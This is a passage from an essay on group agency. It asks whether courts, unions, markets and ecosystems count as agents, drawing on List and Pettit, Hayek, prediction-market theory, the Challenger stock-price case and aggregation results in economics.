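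*Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* places List and Pettit between two older positions: eliminativism, which treats talk of group agents as a metaphor or a mistake, and strong emergentism, which holds that a group has a force of its own over and above its members. List and Pettit think that the votes and the procedure together fully determine what the court decides, with nothing mysterious added. But someone who knew only what each judge thought about the retrial could still get the court's decision wrong.

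Members of large organisations often notice the difference from the inside. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* describes Kira, a composite of several real people, who helps to run the diversity office of a state university. After racist graffiti appears and legislators threaten the budget, the university announces a position that seems to her mostly to balance student welfare against legal and financial stability. Her daily work helps to carry out that position, though it isn't her own.

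The philosopher Manuel Velasquez has pressed the individualist objection for decades (Fourie, 2026, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*). Peter French had argued that a corporation's chart of offices and its decision rules combine the acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation. Velasquez replies that actions always originate in the members. In his view, only people have conscious minds in which beliefs and intentions literally reside, and a corporation has them only "as if", by analogy or because the law attributes them to it. He could say of the retrial case that three people voted and then applied a rule they had agreed on, and that no further thinker reached the conclusion.

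List and Pettit accept that a court acts only if people act. But they deny that a belief has to be in a conscious mind, because they think any state that functions as a belief is one. Fourie reports that List also says social scientists represent firms, courts and states as goal-directed agents and could not otherwise make sense of what these institutions do. A lawyer preparing the next retrial case, for example, studies what the court has held, including rulings that most of its present judges would have voted against.

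Strategic voting gives individualists a better argument than consciousness does. Suppose Judge A wants a retrial but can see that she will lose an honest vote on the grounds for it. She therefore votes, insincerely, that the police forced the confession. With Judge B's vote, that ground now has a majority, and the defendant gets a retrial. To predict this, an observer has to know what Judge A wants and how well she understands the procedure. Treating the court as a single reasoner does not help. List and Pettit regard this as a problem of design, since a group can try to choose procedures that give its members reason to vote honestly. That is a sensible answer, but it implies that the members' private aims sometimes explain a body's decisions better than its own attitudes do. The court's ruling still stands, however, and lower courts have to follow it regardless of Judge A's motives.

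*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend, 2013) raises a puzzle about how a group agent could begin. According to Pettit, individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason together. But it seems that only an agent can undertake something, so the group would already have to be an agent. One answer is that people can do things together without forming an additional agent, as they do when they dance or cook dinner. The founders of a club can adopt its constitution in this way, and after that the club has a procedure of its own. An existing body can also create a new one, as when a parliament sets up a regulator. Bond traders have never undertaken to reason together, and in many countries it would be illegal for them to set prices jointly.

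### Who can speak for the group?

The discursive dilemma shows what an organised body needs, but outsiders rarely see the body's procedure at work. In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014), Pettit distinguishes two kinds of evidence of agency that they can use. One is how a system deals with its impersonal surroundings, as when a cat stalks a bird. The other is how it deals with other agents, for example by making an agreement and keeping it. Pettit argues that for groups, in practice, only the second kind will do.

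Each driver in rush-hour traffic is trying to get home, so when a crash closes a road, the cars spread into the side streets and rejoin the main road beyond the blockage. From a helicopter, the traffic as a whole can look purposeful. But nobody can promise the residents of a side street, on the drivers' behalf, that the traffic will stay away tomorrow, because no driver would be bound by that promise.

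Unlike a market or an ecosystem, a trade union can make commitments through a representative. When its negotiator says that the union will accept a 4% rise and end the strike, she commits members who are not at the negotiations. If they keep striking, the employer can accuse the union of breaking its word, and other members can demand that the strikers return to work. Pettit later divided this capacity into several elements: the members must go along with the arrangement, authorise a voice to speak for the group, and construct what that voice says, and the group must be capable of committing itself. The discursive dilemma explains why authorising a spokeswoman is not enough. If she simply reported the majority view on each question, she would sooner or later contradict herself, and nobody could rely on her promises.

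The strategists who explain on television what "the market" thinks cannot commit it to anything. If a finance minister made a bargain with one of them, bond traders would still be free to sell the next day.

The honeybee swarm makes no promises either, yet it met List and Pettit's conditions for agency. This does not refute Pettit, whose claim concerns human groups. Biologists can test a swarm by setting out nest boxes, and they know that hardly any bee has seen enough of the boxes to compare them. People, by contrast, are clever enough that their separate aims usually explain what a crowd does, so an observer needs further evidence before counting the crowd as another agent. The fact that no one can make commitments for the bond market is therefore some evidence, though not conclusive, that it isn't an agent, while a forest's lack of a spokesman is no evidence either way.

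### Made orders and grown orders

In *Kinds of Order in Society* (1964), the economist Friedrich Hayek distinguishes kinds of order by how they come about. He contrasts an organisation, in which somebody arranges the parts according to a plan, with a spontaneous order, which forms as each part responds to its own circumstances under common rules. Iron filings on a sheet of paper above a magnet form a spontaneous order. Anyone who knows the rules they follow can predict the general shape of the pattern but not where each filing will lie. In a market, people respond to events that they know nothing about. A baker who finds that the price of flour has risen may buy less of it without hearing of the drought that caused the rise.

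*The Confusion of Language in Political Thought* (Hayek, 1968) uses the Greek words *taxis* for a made order and *cosmos* for a grown one. A made order serves a common ranking of ends. Hospital managers, for example, can rank emergency surgery above routine checks and move staff and money accordingly. A market has no such ranking. One customer can buy steel for an ambulance and another for a yacht without anyone having settled which purpose matters more. Hayek thought the word "economy" was misleading because it suggests a household with one budget and one list of priorities, so he proposed "catallaxy" for the market order.

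*"Kinds of Order in Society" Part II* (2021), on the blog Cafe Hayek, points out that people can therefore judge everyone in an organisation by how well they serve its goals. A porter who sells the hospital's beds has failed the hospital. A dealer who sells steel at a loss may have failed her employer, but it would be odd to say that she has failed the steel market.

The absence of a plan does not by itself rule out that a market is an agent. Hayek counts biological organisms among the spontaneous orders, and a cheetah is an agent on most accounts although nobody designed it. Being planned is also not enough to make something an agent, since a railway timetable is planned but is not an agent. Firms use dispersed knowledge as markets do, so this does not distinguish them either. Hayek points out that an organiser has to rely on rules more than on specific commands, because he wants his staff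 to use knowledge that he does not have.

So Hayek's contrast depends mainly on the common ranking of ends, which closely resembles Samir Okasha's unity of purpose. A cheetah's heart and legs contribute to the same ends. Buyers and sellers share an interest in honest weights and in contracts that courts will enforce, but they still want different prices. In a forest, a beetle and the pine it bores into lack even this much agreement, because they have no common rules that either would want enforced.

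### Collectives, coalitions and combinations

Groups that share an aim but have no organisation do not clearly fit either of Hayek's two orders. In her book *Group Duties* (2019), which she summarises in *Precis of Group Duties*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins calls such groups coalitions and distinguishes them from collectives and combinations. The members of a collective, such as a university, share a procedure for making decisions as a group, and the procedure could take moral considerations into account. The members of a coalition have no such procedure, but they each hold a certain goal, know this about one another and are ready to work together towards it. Her example is liberals. Any other collection of agents, such as humankind as a whole, is a combination.

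Collins sets a lower bar for collectives than List and Pettit set for group agents. A collective may last minutes or centuries, and it can be run by a dictator or by conversation. A few friends who stop on a ski slope, discuss the routes and agree on one would qualify. They need some way of reaching a decision that is the group's, but it doesn't have to involve a constitution or a formal vote.

Collins uses the division to argue that only collectives can have duties, because a duty calls for a decision. Much of the earlier debate was about whether unorganised groups have abilities. She considers this question a distraction, since they plainly do. Humankind could end the fossil fuel industry, but it doesn't follow that humankind can decide to. Similarly, bond traders can together make it ruinously expensive for a government to borrow, but this power is not evidence that they, or the market,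 decided to use it.

By her definitions, the participants in a market are usually a combination. Some of them may temporarily form a coalition, for example when small investors urge one another on a public forum to buy a company's shares and drive up the price. A forest fits none of her categories, because even a combination must consist of agents. Even if beetles count as agents, a forest also contains soil, water and dead wood, which do not.

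### Correcting mistakes and answering complaints

Markets remove some inconsistencies. If a share costs less in Frankfurt than in London, traders buy it in Frankfurt and sell it in London until the gap has almost closed. They do this for profit, so they leave a gap alone if exploiting it would cost more than they would earn. By contrast, a court that finds it has contradicted itself has a reason to resolve the contradiction even if none of its judges gains anything.

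Institutions also differ from markets in that they can respond to complaints about what they have done. If a bank overcharges a customer, the customer can write to the bank, which can investigate, explain itself or return the money. A farmer ruined by a fall in the wheat price can complain to an exchange, a ministry or a large grain trader, but each of these can answer only for its own actions, not for the price.

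| | Organised institution | Market | Ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Rules say who belongs, and members usually know that they do | People take part by trading | Organisms take part by living there and affecting one another |
| Boundary | The body's own rules draw it | It depends on which goods buyers treat as substitutes and which sellers they can reach | Ecologists draw it, often by tracing cycles of food, materials or energy |
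| Decision procedure | Votes, orders or discussion | None for the whole; prices result from many separate bargains | None |
| Correction of inconsistency | Members can revise one decision because it conflicts with another | Traders close price gaps that they can profit from | It makes no judgments that could conflict |
| Answering a complaint | An official can give reasons and offer redress | Participants and regulators can answer only for their own acts | Owners and managers can answer only for their own acts |

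### Exchanges and fisheries

Real groups do not always stay in one category. In *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, Schwenkenbecher finds Collins's categories too rigid for a messy social reality. Her opening example is a trail ride on which one of three friends had a bad fall and the other two stopped to help. She would start from what the people involved know about their situation, because this allows for more fluidity than sorting groups into fixed kinds.

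An exchange with a rulebook combines a market and an organised institution. On 8 March 2022 the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange briefly passed $100,000 a tonne, about four times its level a week earlier. The company that runs the exchange suspended trading and cancelled the trades already made that day. Two investment firms, Elliott and Jane Street, sued over lost profits, and in 2023 the High Court in London ruled for the exchange. The firms could sue the exchange because it has managers who made a decision and could be asked to defend it, but nobody could have sued the nickel market for the price rise.

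This fits Hayek's view that a spontaneous order needs an organisation to enforce its rules, but that enforcement secures only the order's general character and not its details. The exchange decided which trades would stand, but let buyers and sellers find a price for nickel when trading resumed. If its managers had then set the price themselves every morning, the exchange would have been closer to a planning office.

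A managed fishery combines an organised institution with an ecosystem. A public agency surveys the fish, sets a total catch for the year and divides it among the boats. When the stock falls, the agency cuts the catch, and the stock may recover. Only the agency has an estimate of the stock and a target for it, though the fishery as a whole can look goal-directed. In the 1980s Canadian government scientists overestimated the stock of northern cod, and in 1992, after it had collapsed, the government closed the fishery. Fishing communities could blame the government for allowing too large a catch, because the error was made by the institution and not by the fish.

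Some fisheries have no regulatory agency in charge, such as the one at Alanya, Turkey, that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Each September the fishers there drew lots for a list of named fishing spots, then moved one spot a day so that everyone got a turn at the best places. The rota is an institution in North's sense. The fishers looked like a collective when they agreed on the list and drew the lots. For most of the year, though, they were separate people trying to catch fish, each with a strong interest in whether the fisher at the next spot had moved on as the rota required.

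## Does a market hold beliefs?

A market has no votes or spokesman to give it opinions, but it has prices. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that prices use much knowledge that no participant has in full. If he was right, a price might function as the market's own belief, much as the number of scouts backing a nest site seems to function as the swarm's.

### What the price of tin leaves out

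Hayek was arguing against central planning. He thought planners might gather scientific knowledge by appointing the right experts, but would miss knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house may come up for sale next month. A planner working from statistics would lose such knowledge, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality.

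Hayek used tin to show how a market adjusts to change. Suppose a mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. Either way, the price rises. Manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes, which raises the price of the substitutes, and the effect spreads through many industries. Most of those who adjust know little about the cause, and they don't need to, because they should economise on tin in both cases. Hayek wrote that no member of the market surveys the whole field, but that their limited fields of vision overlap enough to pass the information on. The result is one that a single mind with all the information might conceivably have reached.

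However, a price is a single number, so it leaves things out just as statistics do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Markets* cites recent work, by Elizabeth Anderson and others, on local knowledge that nobody can standardise and that prices often simplify in harmful ways. A tin buyer can't tell from the price whether the mine has flooded or its miners are on strike over unsafe shafts. She might care which it is, and knowing would help her guess how long the shortage will last.

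Hayek could accept this, since he thought a merit of prices was that people need to know so little. On his account, local knowledge stays with the "man on the spot", who combines it with the price. If so, most of the knowledge a market uses is in its participants' heads, and the price of tin is at most a belief about how scarce tin is.

### A market that learns when its traders do not

The best formal case that a market itself holds beliefs comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise. Many people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% probability. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) works out what the price would be if every trader followed the Kelly rule, which makes a bettor's wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run.

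Let m be the price, and p the probability that a trader gives the event. If p is above m, the Kelly rule tells her to stake the fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on the contract. If p is below m, she stakes (m − p)/m on the opposite contract, which costs 1 − m. In both cases a trader with wealth w ends up with

w(p − m) / (m(1 − m))

contracts, where a negative number means a bet against the event. Each contract needs someone on the other side, so these numbers must add up to zero across all traders. That happens only when

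m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

with each w now standing for a trader's share of the total wealth. The price is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth.

Suppose Ann has $600 and gives the event a probability of 0.8, while Ben has $400 and gives it 0.3. The price is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. Ann stakes half her money on 500 contracts at 60 cents each, and Ben stakes half of his on 500 opposite contracts at 40 cents each. If the event occurs, Ann collects $500 and has $800, while Ben has $200 left. They then bet on another event of the same kind, with their probabilities unchanged. The new price is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. If the first event had not occurred, the new price would have been 0.45.

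Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives the same numbers. Someone who is 60% confident that Ann is right and 40% confident that Ben is should become 80% confident in Ann after seeing the event occur, because 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.60 = 0.80. Each trader's share of wealth corresponds to the degree of confidence in that trader. This correspondence holds for any number of traders and either outcome.

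Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 traders who began with equal wealth and held fixed beliefs about an event's probability, spread at random between 0 and 1. The traders bet on the event 150 times. Its true probability was 0.5, and the price closely followed the proportion of rounds in which it had occurred so far. The price moved only because money passed from worse forecasters to better ones.

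Forecasts can also be scored with a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. Over any number of rounds, the price's total penalty exceeds that of any trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is the share of wealth she started with. This holds for any outcomes, even if an adversary picks them. With 100 traders who start with equal wealth, the limit is about 4.6 in total, whether they bet ten times or a million. The limit exists because a trader who forecasts better than the price keeps winning money from the others, and her share of the wealth can't exceed 100%.

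This closely resembles the retrial case. The first price implies a probability of 0.60, which is neither Ann's view nor Ben's. The implied probability then rises to 0.70, although neither of them has changed their mind. Interviews after each bet would show no sign that either had learnt anything.

### How much the result assumes

Every trader in the model follows the Kelly rule, takes the price as given and does not use it to infer what others know. The operator takes no cut, nobody brings in new money, and each bet settles before the next begins.

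Many real gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, which is equivalent to staking the full amount based on a belief between their own and the market's price. The price is then an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by both wealth and confidence. In a simulation where everyone staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating and gave recent outcomes more weight than old ones. If some traders bet by other rules, the Kelly bettors may end up with the money despite forecasting worse, which may make the price less accurate.

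The assumption about new money matters more for whether the price is a belief. Suppose that before Ann and Ben have made any bets, an aunt leaves Ann $1,000. Ann now has $1,600 of the $2,000 in the market, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The price is 0.70, the same as if the event had occurred, even though the inheritance is not evidence about the outcome.

Somebody also has to decide whether the event occurred, and the traders can hardly do it themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that markets in general often handle dispersed knowledge with the help of "epistemic infrastructures" that other institutions provide.

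### Share prices after the Challenger accident

Shares never settle as bets do, so the model applies to them only loosely. The best-known evidence that share prices can reveal something nobody has announced comes from the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. In *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, Maloney and Mulherin (2003) studied the shares of the shuttle's four main contractors.

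| Company | Work on the shuttle | Fall in share price that day | Share of sales from NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 11.86% | 18.23% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 3.25% | 10.95% |
| Rockwell International | The shuttle and its main engines | 2.48% | 11.86% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 2.14% | 8.53% |

Investors began selling all four stocks within minutes of the news. The New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Thiokol at 11:52 because so many people wanted to sell. By the close, the other three had recovered much of their losses, while Thiokol had kept falling. The next day's New York Times reported fears of a leak in the fuel tank, which Martin Marietta made. More than four months later, a presidential commission blamed the seals in Thiokol's boosters, which had lost their resilience in the cold. Thiokol's shares had lost about $200 million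 in value on the day of the accident. Maloney and Mulherin estimate that the accident eventually cost the company roughly the same amount, mostly in lost profits from a later rocket contract that it decided not to bid for.

The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005) in *Crowds and market caps*, suggested a more ordinary explanation. The shuttle was going to be grounded whatever the cause, and a rocket specialist had more to lose from that than three big diversified firms. James Surowiecki, who had popularised the case in *The Wisdom of Crowds*, replied that Thiokol was diversified too, since it also made salt, chemicals and airbags. Maloney and Mulherin had already tried to rule out Quiggin's explanation using the last column of the table, arguing that Thiokol should have fallen by about 4.5% if lost NASA business were the only reason. An earlier study, *Catastrophic events, contagion,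 and stock market efficiency*, concluded that the market had picked out Thiokol as the firm most likely to be affected. That doesn't necessarily mean the market had identified it as the firm at fault.

The loss of the shuttle Columbia in February 2003 makes the original case look weaker. *Shuttle disaster affects aerospace stocks* (2003) reports that the hardest-hit company on the next trading day was Alliant Techsystems, which by then built the boosters. Its shares fell 11.7%, almost exactly as much as Thiokol's had in 1986. But this accident happened because foam from the fuel tank had damaged the wing, not because of the boosters. Shares in the tank's maker, Lockheed Martin, fell only about 3%, according to a report quoted in the comments on John Q's post. The broadcaster KSL attributed Alliant's fall to worries about the halt in flights. Traders may also have remembered 1986, or people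 may simply sell shares in the rocket maker after any rocket accident. Either habit would have picked out the right company in 1986 but the wrong one in 2003.

Even if traders did identify the culprit in 1986, nobody knows how. Maloney and Mulherin found no record of sales by Thiokol insiders that day, though engineers and junior managers did not have to report their trades. Much of the price fall came while the exchange had suspended trading in the shares. In Ann and Ben's market, the price moved because money changed hands while opinions stayed fixed. In 1986, traders apparently changed their minds, and the new price may have been only a summary of their new opinions.

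The events before the launch also pose a problem for the view that the market had a belief of its own. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol had known about the seals for at least a year, and on the morning of the launch some of Thiokol's advised waiting because of the cold. Yet the share price edged up that morning, and there had been no unusual trading before earlier launches either. Hayek insisted, in a dispute with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, that a conclusion follows only for a mind that has all the relevant facts at once. Investors could look up the weather but knew nothing about the seals, and the engineers who knew about both apparently did not trade, so the price did not reflect what they knew.

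### Sixty per cent of what?

In the Kelly result, the price is an average of traders' beliefs, but this depends on their attitude to risk. Manski's *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005) considers risk-neutral traders who stake their whole budget on whichever side looks cheap. A contract and its opposite together cost $1, so if the contract on an event costs 60 cents, 60% of the money must come from people who think the event's probability is above 0.60. You can't tell from the price how far above 0.60 their estimates are, or how far below it the other traders' estimates are.

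The average belief could therefore be anywhere between 0.36 and 0.84. It is close to 0.36 if the 60% think the probability is barely above 0.60 and the others think the event nearly impossible. It is close to 0.84 if the 60% are nearly certain and the others are just below 0.60. For a price m, the limits are m² and 2m − m².

In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied to Manski that the price is usually close to the average belief in a broad class of models. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) questions whether anyone had claimed that the price was the average belief. It argues that supporters of these markets claim only that the price predicts well, and that Manski does not show that anything else predicts better.

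The blog's reply is more useful for deciding whether markets have beliefs. A market's belief need not be the average of its traders' beliefs, just as a court's ruling is not the average of its judges' opinions. But Manski's argument still makes it hard to say what the market believes, because the price could move if traders became more willing to gamble, even if the evidence and everyone's opinions stayed the same. The best reason to read a price of 60 cents as a 60% probability would be a track record in which events at that price happen about 60% of the time. Racetrack odds don't quite match results in this way, because favourites tend to win more often than their odds imply and outsiders less often.

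### When prices lose touch

In a bubble, someone may pay $80 for a share that she thinks is worth $10, because she expects to sell it for $100. If enough people do this, the price no longer reflects anyone's estimate of what the share is worth.

Prices can also be inconsistent with each other. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, at about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. At the end of the first day, a Palm share cost about $95 and a 3Com share about $82. Anyone who wanted Palm shares could have got them more cheaply by buying 3Com shares, which also included a stake in the rest of 3Com's business. Many traders noticed, but to profit from the gap they had to borrow Palm shares and sell them, and few were available to borrow.

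Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* reports that in the "flash crash" of May 2010, shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds, and some Apple shares traded at nearly $100,000. These prices are hard to see as beliefs about either company, even mistaken ones.

Mistakes alone do not show that a system has no beliefs, since people and swarms make them too. But bubbles show that a price tracks a company's worth only while well-informed traders can make money by correcting the price.

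### Does the price guide anything?

Accuracy is not enough for belief, because a representation in List and Pettit's sense also has to guide what the system does. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online forecasting contest, ProbabilitySports, in which the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. The contest does nothing with that average, so few people would call it the contest's belief.

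Prediction markets do badly on this part of the test. The price affects how much Ann and Ben stake, but after that, the only thing that happens is that one pays the other. A campaign manager may move advertising money to another state because of the price in an election market, but then the price guides the campaign, not the market.

The price of tin is more like the reading inside a thermostat. When it rises, manufacturers use less tin and mines that were too expensive to run may reopen. The price can guide behaviour even though it works only through the people who read it, just as a quorum guides a swarm only through individual scouts. But the scouts' piping leads to one flight to one tree, while a higher tin price leads one firm to switch to aluminium, another to raise its prices and a third to sell its stockpile. Together, these responses still fairly reliably lead people to save tin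 where they can most easily do without it.

So the markets with the best evidence that their prices track facts are those whose prices guide behavior least. An election shows whether the odds were sensible, but no later event shows whether last year's tin price was right. The tin price still tracks how scarce tin is and changes how people use it, and as a representation of scarcity it is about as good as the swarm's tally of dancers. But List and Pettit's agents act on their representations in pursuit of goals. The swarm uses its tally to find a home, while it is much less clear what goal the tin price would serve, apart from the separate purposes of the people who buy and sell tin.

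## Does a market want anything?

Markets seem most goal-directed when someone tries to stop them. When a government caps the price of a good, buyers still compete for it by queuing, accepting lower quality, or secretly paying the seller extra. When a government bans a trade, smugglers and middlemen in other countries tend to take it over. Where a currency collapses, people go on trading in dollars or cigarettes. In each case, exchange continues in another form despite the obstacle, much as the can-collecting robot changes course when someone moves its can.

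When a government caps a price, queues can bring the total cost to buyers back up. Suppose it caps petrol at $1 a litre, when there is only enough for the drivers who would pay $1.50. A driver who buys 40 litres now saves $20 compared with paying $1.50 a litre. If everyone's time is worth $20 an hour, the queue grows until the wait is an hour, because any shorter wait would attract more drivers than there is petrol for. Each litre then costs drivers $1.50 again, $1 in cash and 50 cents in time.

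A blogger who made this argument in 2026 proposed four tests of agency that don't require a mind or headquarters. The tests are whether a thing persists and adapts as its surroundings change, whether past dealings shape its later behaviour in ways that no single participant accounts for, whether it responds to different interventions in different, structured ways, and whether it recovers from disruption. The blogger considered the market a borderline case and reached no verdict.

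Markets do well on these tests, but so do rivers. In a market, contracts and stocks of goods preserve the effects of past events, a price cap leads to queues while a ban leads to smuggling, and trade usually resumes after a war. A river lasts for thousands of years, and the channel cut by old floods steers new ones. Its water rises behind a dam but runs faster through a narrow channel. If a landslide blocks the valley, the water backs up and spills over at the lowest point.

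Some of the market's persistence also follows from scarcity alone. If 1,500 drivers want petrol and there is enough for 1,000, then 500 will go without under any policy, and some method has to determine which 500. A free price favours drivers with money, a queue favours drivers with time, and bribery favours drivers who know the station owner. These outcomes differ, so it is hard to name one that the market was steering towards. The bribes are easily explained by what the driver and the owner each want.

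### Two consistent buyers and an inconsistent pair

Economists use a stricter method and infer what someone wants from what she buys. If she picks one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has shown what economists call a revealed preference for the first. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, she must not then pick the second basket when she could have afforded the first. Economists can apply the same test to a whole market by treating everyone's combined purchases as the choice of a single shopper.

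Suppose Ann and Bob each have $12 to spend on two goods, X and Y. Ann buys six of X first and spends whatever is left on Y. Bob buys six of Y first and spends whatever is left on X.

| Price of X and of Y | Ann buys | Bob buys | Together they buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 and $1 | 6 X | 3 X and 6 Y | 9 X and 6 Y |
| $1 and $2 | 6 X and 3 Y | 6 Y | 6 X and 9 Y |

The pair spent $24 each time. At the first prices, they bought 9 X and 6 Y, although 6 X and 9 Y would have cost only $21. At the second prices, they bought 6 X and 9 Y, although 9 X and 6 Y would have cost only $21. They chose each basket over the other, so no single ranking of baskets can explain both choices.

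Neither Ann nor Bob is inconsistent. At the first prices, Ann's second basket would have cost $15, which was more than she had, and Bob could not have afforded his first basket at the second prices. A change in prices also changes what each person's money will buy. When Y is cheap, Bob has $6 left after buying his six units of Y, and he spends it on X. The pair therefore buy more X when it is expensive than when it is cheap, but not because either of them likes high prices.

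### What survives when economists add people up

In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that such cases are not unusual, at least in theory. Their results concern excess demand, which is the amount of each good people want to hold at given prices minus the amount they already own. If every consumer has textbook preferences, total excess demand has three properties. It changes without jumps as prices change. Its value, summed over all goods, is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell. And it depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price leaves it unchanged.

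Surprisingly, the converse also holds. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that for any function of prices with these three properties, however odd its shape, there is a set of consumers, each with textbook preferences, whose total excess demand matches it (provided that no price is too close to zero). The weak axiom is not among the three properties, so each consumer can satisfy it while the total does not. Making consumers more alike does not help much, since Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that the result still holds if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income.

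This matters even for the modest claim that a market is goal-directed. A thermostat has one setting, but an economy of perfectly consistent people may have several sets of prices at which supply equals demand. Some of these may be unstable, so that a small disturbance sends prices further away instead of back. Kirman adds in a footnote that the standard theory does not explain who changes the prices if all the participants take them as given.

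Kirman criticised macroeconomists' habit of modelling all the consumers in a country as one "representative individual" who maximises a single utility function, a numerical score for how much she likes each outcome. He thought this individual deserved "a decent burial". Even when economists can construct an individual whose choices match people's combined choices, a new policy can break the match. For example, a rule about how much of their own money investors must put up when they borrow to buy shares affects only some investors. After the rule, all investors' combined behaviour may fit a representative with different preferences.

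The representative individual can also prefer one situation to another when everyone she represents prefers the second. Michael Jerison gave the first numerical example in 1984. Kirman rightly regards this as a fatal flaw in using her to judge policies, but it does not by itself show that the market lacks preferences of its own. A court can refuse a retrial that all of its judges would grant, and philosophers treat that as evidence that the court has a view distinct from theirs. However, the court has a procedure that puts its view into effect, while the representative's ranking has none. Buyers don't consult her ranking or defer to it when their own preferences differ.

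The representative individual has also not always helped economists predict behaviour, which Daniel Dennett's intentional stance would require it to do. Economists who modelled American consumers as one person expected spending to react more sharply to changes in income than it did. Some tried to save the model by giving that person more elaborate beliefs about the distant future. Kirman points to a simpler explanation by Richard Clarida, who modelled people of different ages, each saving for retirement, and found that their total spending was as smooth as the spending that had puzzled economists.

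### When one ranking does fit

Economists have long known some conditions under which people's demands add up to those of one consumer. This happens if everybody has the same preferences and buys goods in the same proportions whether rich or poor. It also happens if people have different preferences, as long as the proportions each person buys don't depend on income and each person's share of total income never changes.

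Suppose Ann now always spends two thirds of her income on X, and Bob one third of his. If their incomes are equal, together they spend half of their money on X at any prices, as a single consumer with tastes midway between theirs would. But if Ann's income becomes three times Bob's, they spend seven twelfths on X. An observer who saw only the totals would conclude that the single consumer had come to like X more, though neither Ann's tastes nor Bob's have changed. Something similar happened in the prediction market where an inheritance moved the price.

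In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv require a representative agent to have preferences with the same structure as those of the people it represents, not just to make matching choices. They find that this is possible only if utility is linear in what people receive, so that a tenth loaf of bread is worth as much to someone as the first. This is rarely true of bread or of most other goods.

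Kirman also describes a more hopeful line of research, which relies on differences between people. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that if each income class contains a smaller proportion of people than the one below it, total demand for each good falls as its price rises, and there is a single, stable set of equilibrium prices. Jean-Michel Grandmont later got a similar result from widely spread preferences, and his consumers had only to stay within their budgets, not to maximise anything. So a market can look orderly without any order in its members' choices. This helps to explain why demand is usually orderly in practice, but it makes that order weaker evidence that anyone or anything is pursuing a goal.

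The Japanese economist Takashi Negishi offered a different way of finding one objective in a market. In 1960 he showed that, under standard assumptions, a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities,

a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …

where u₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is the weight it gets, and so on. To see why, suppose that someone shared out the goods so as to make this sum as large as possible. An extra unit of bread would then have to add the same amount to the sum whoever received it, so for each person

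weight × extra utility from the bread = price of the bread.

In a market, each person shops until

extra utility from the bread = price of the bread × extra utility from her last dollar.

The two conditions agree if each person's weight is 1 divided by the utility she gets from her last dollar. A rich person usually gets little utility from her last dollar, so her weight is large. If Ann and Bob have the logarithmic utilities that lead people to spend fixed shares of their income, their weights are proportional to their incomes.

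Negishi's result is as close as standard economics comes to a goal for the market as a whole, but the weights depend on what people own to begin with. If Ann inherits a house, the sum that the market maximises changes. An economist also has to work out the equilibrium to learn the weights, so she cannot use the sum to predict the equilibrium the way she can use a chess player's wish to win to help predict his moves. And a system can maximise or minimise a quantity without wanting to, as a soap film does when it takes the shape with the smallest area across a wire loop.

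### Hard to exploit, but with no ranking

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, came to the question from financial markets. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, he recalls wondering what a market's utility function is after combining two ideas. The efficient market hypothesis implies that nobody can reliably extract money from a financial market. According to what he calls coherence theorems, a system from which nobody can extract money must act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function.

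The reasoning behind such theorems is easiest to see with someone whose preferences go in a circle. If she prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, a dealer can charge her a cent for each swap until she has no money left. The dealer cannot do this to someone whose preferences do not go in a circle.

But as *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) points out, a system can avoid circular preferences without ranking everything. Consider the case of a two-member committee that orders pizza and changes its order only if both members agree. One member cares only about getting pepperoni and the other only about getting mushrooms. Whichever pizza the committee has, it won't swap it for the other. It isn't indifferent between them, because it would still refuse if the other pizza were slightly better. No dealer can exploit the committee, even though it has no ranking of the two pizzas.

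Wentworth argued that a market resembles this committee, since each trader can refuse any deal that leaves her worse off. The market also has a hidden internal state, which is the distribution of wealth. Two markets with the same prices may respond differently to the same offer if wealth is distributed differently, as with Ann and Bob's spending on X. The traders will never all agree to simply move wealth from some of them to others, so the market as a whole has no preference between distributions. A commenter on the post searched the economics literature and found no formal proof that markets in general lack a utility function. The example of the two buyers with $12 each shows that some markets do lack one, at least if the function has to rank total quantities.

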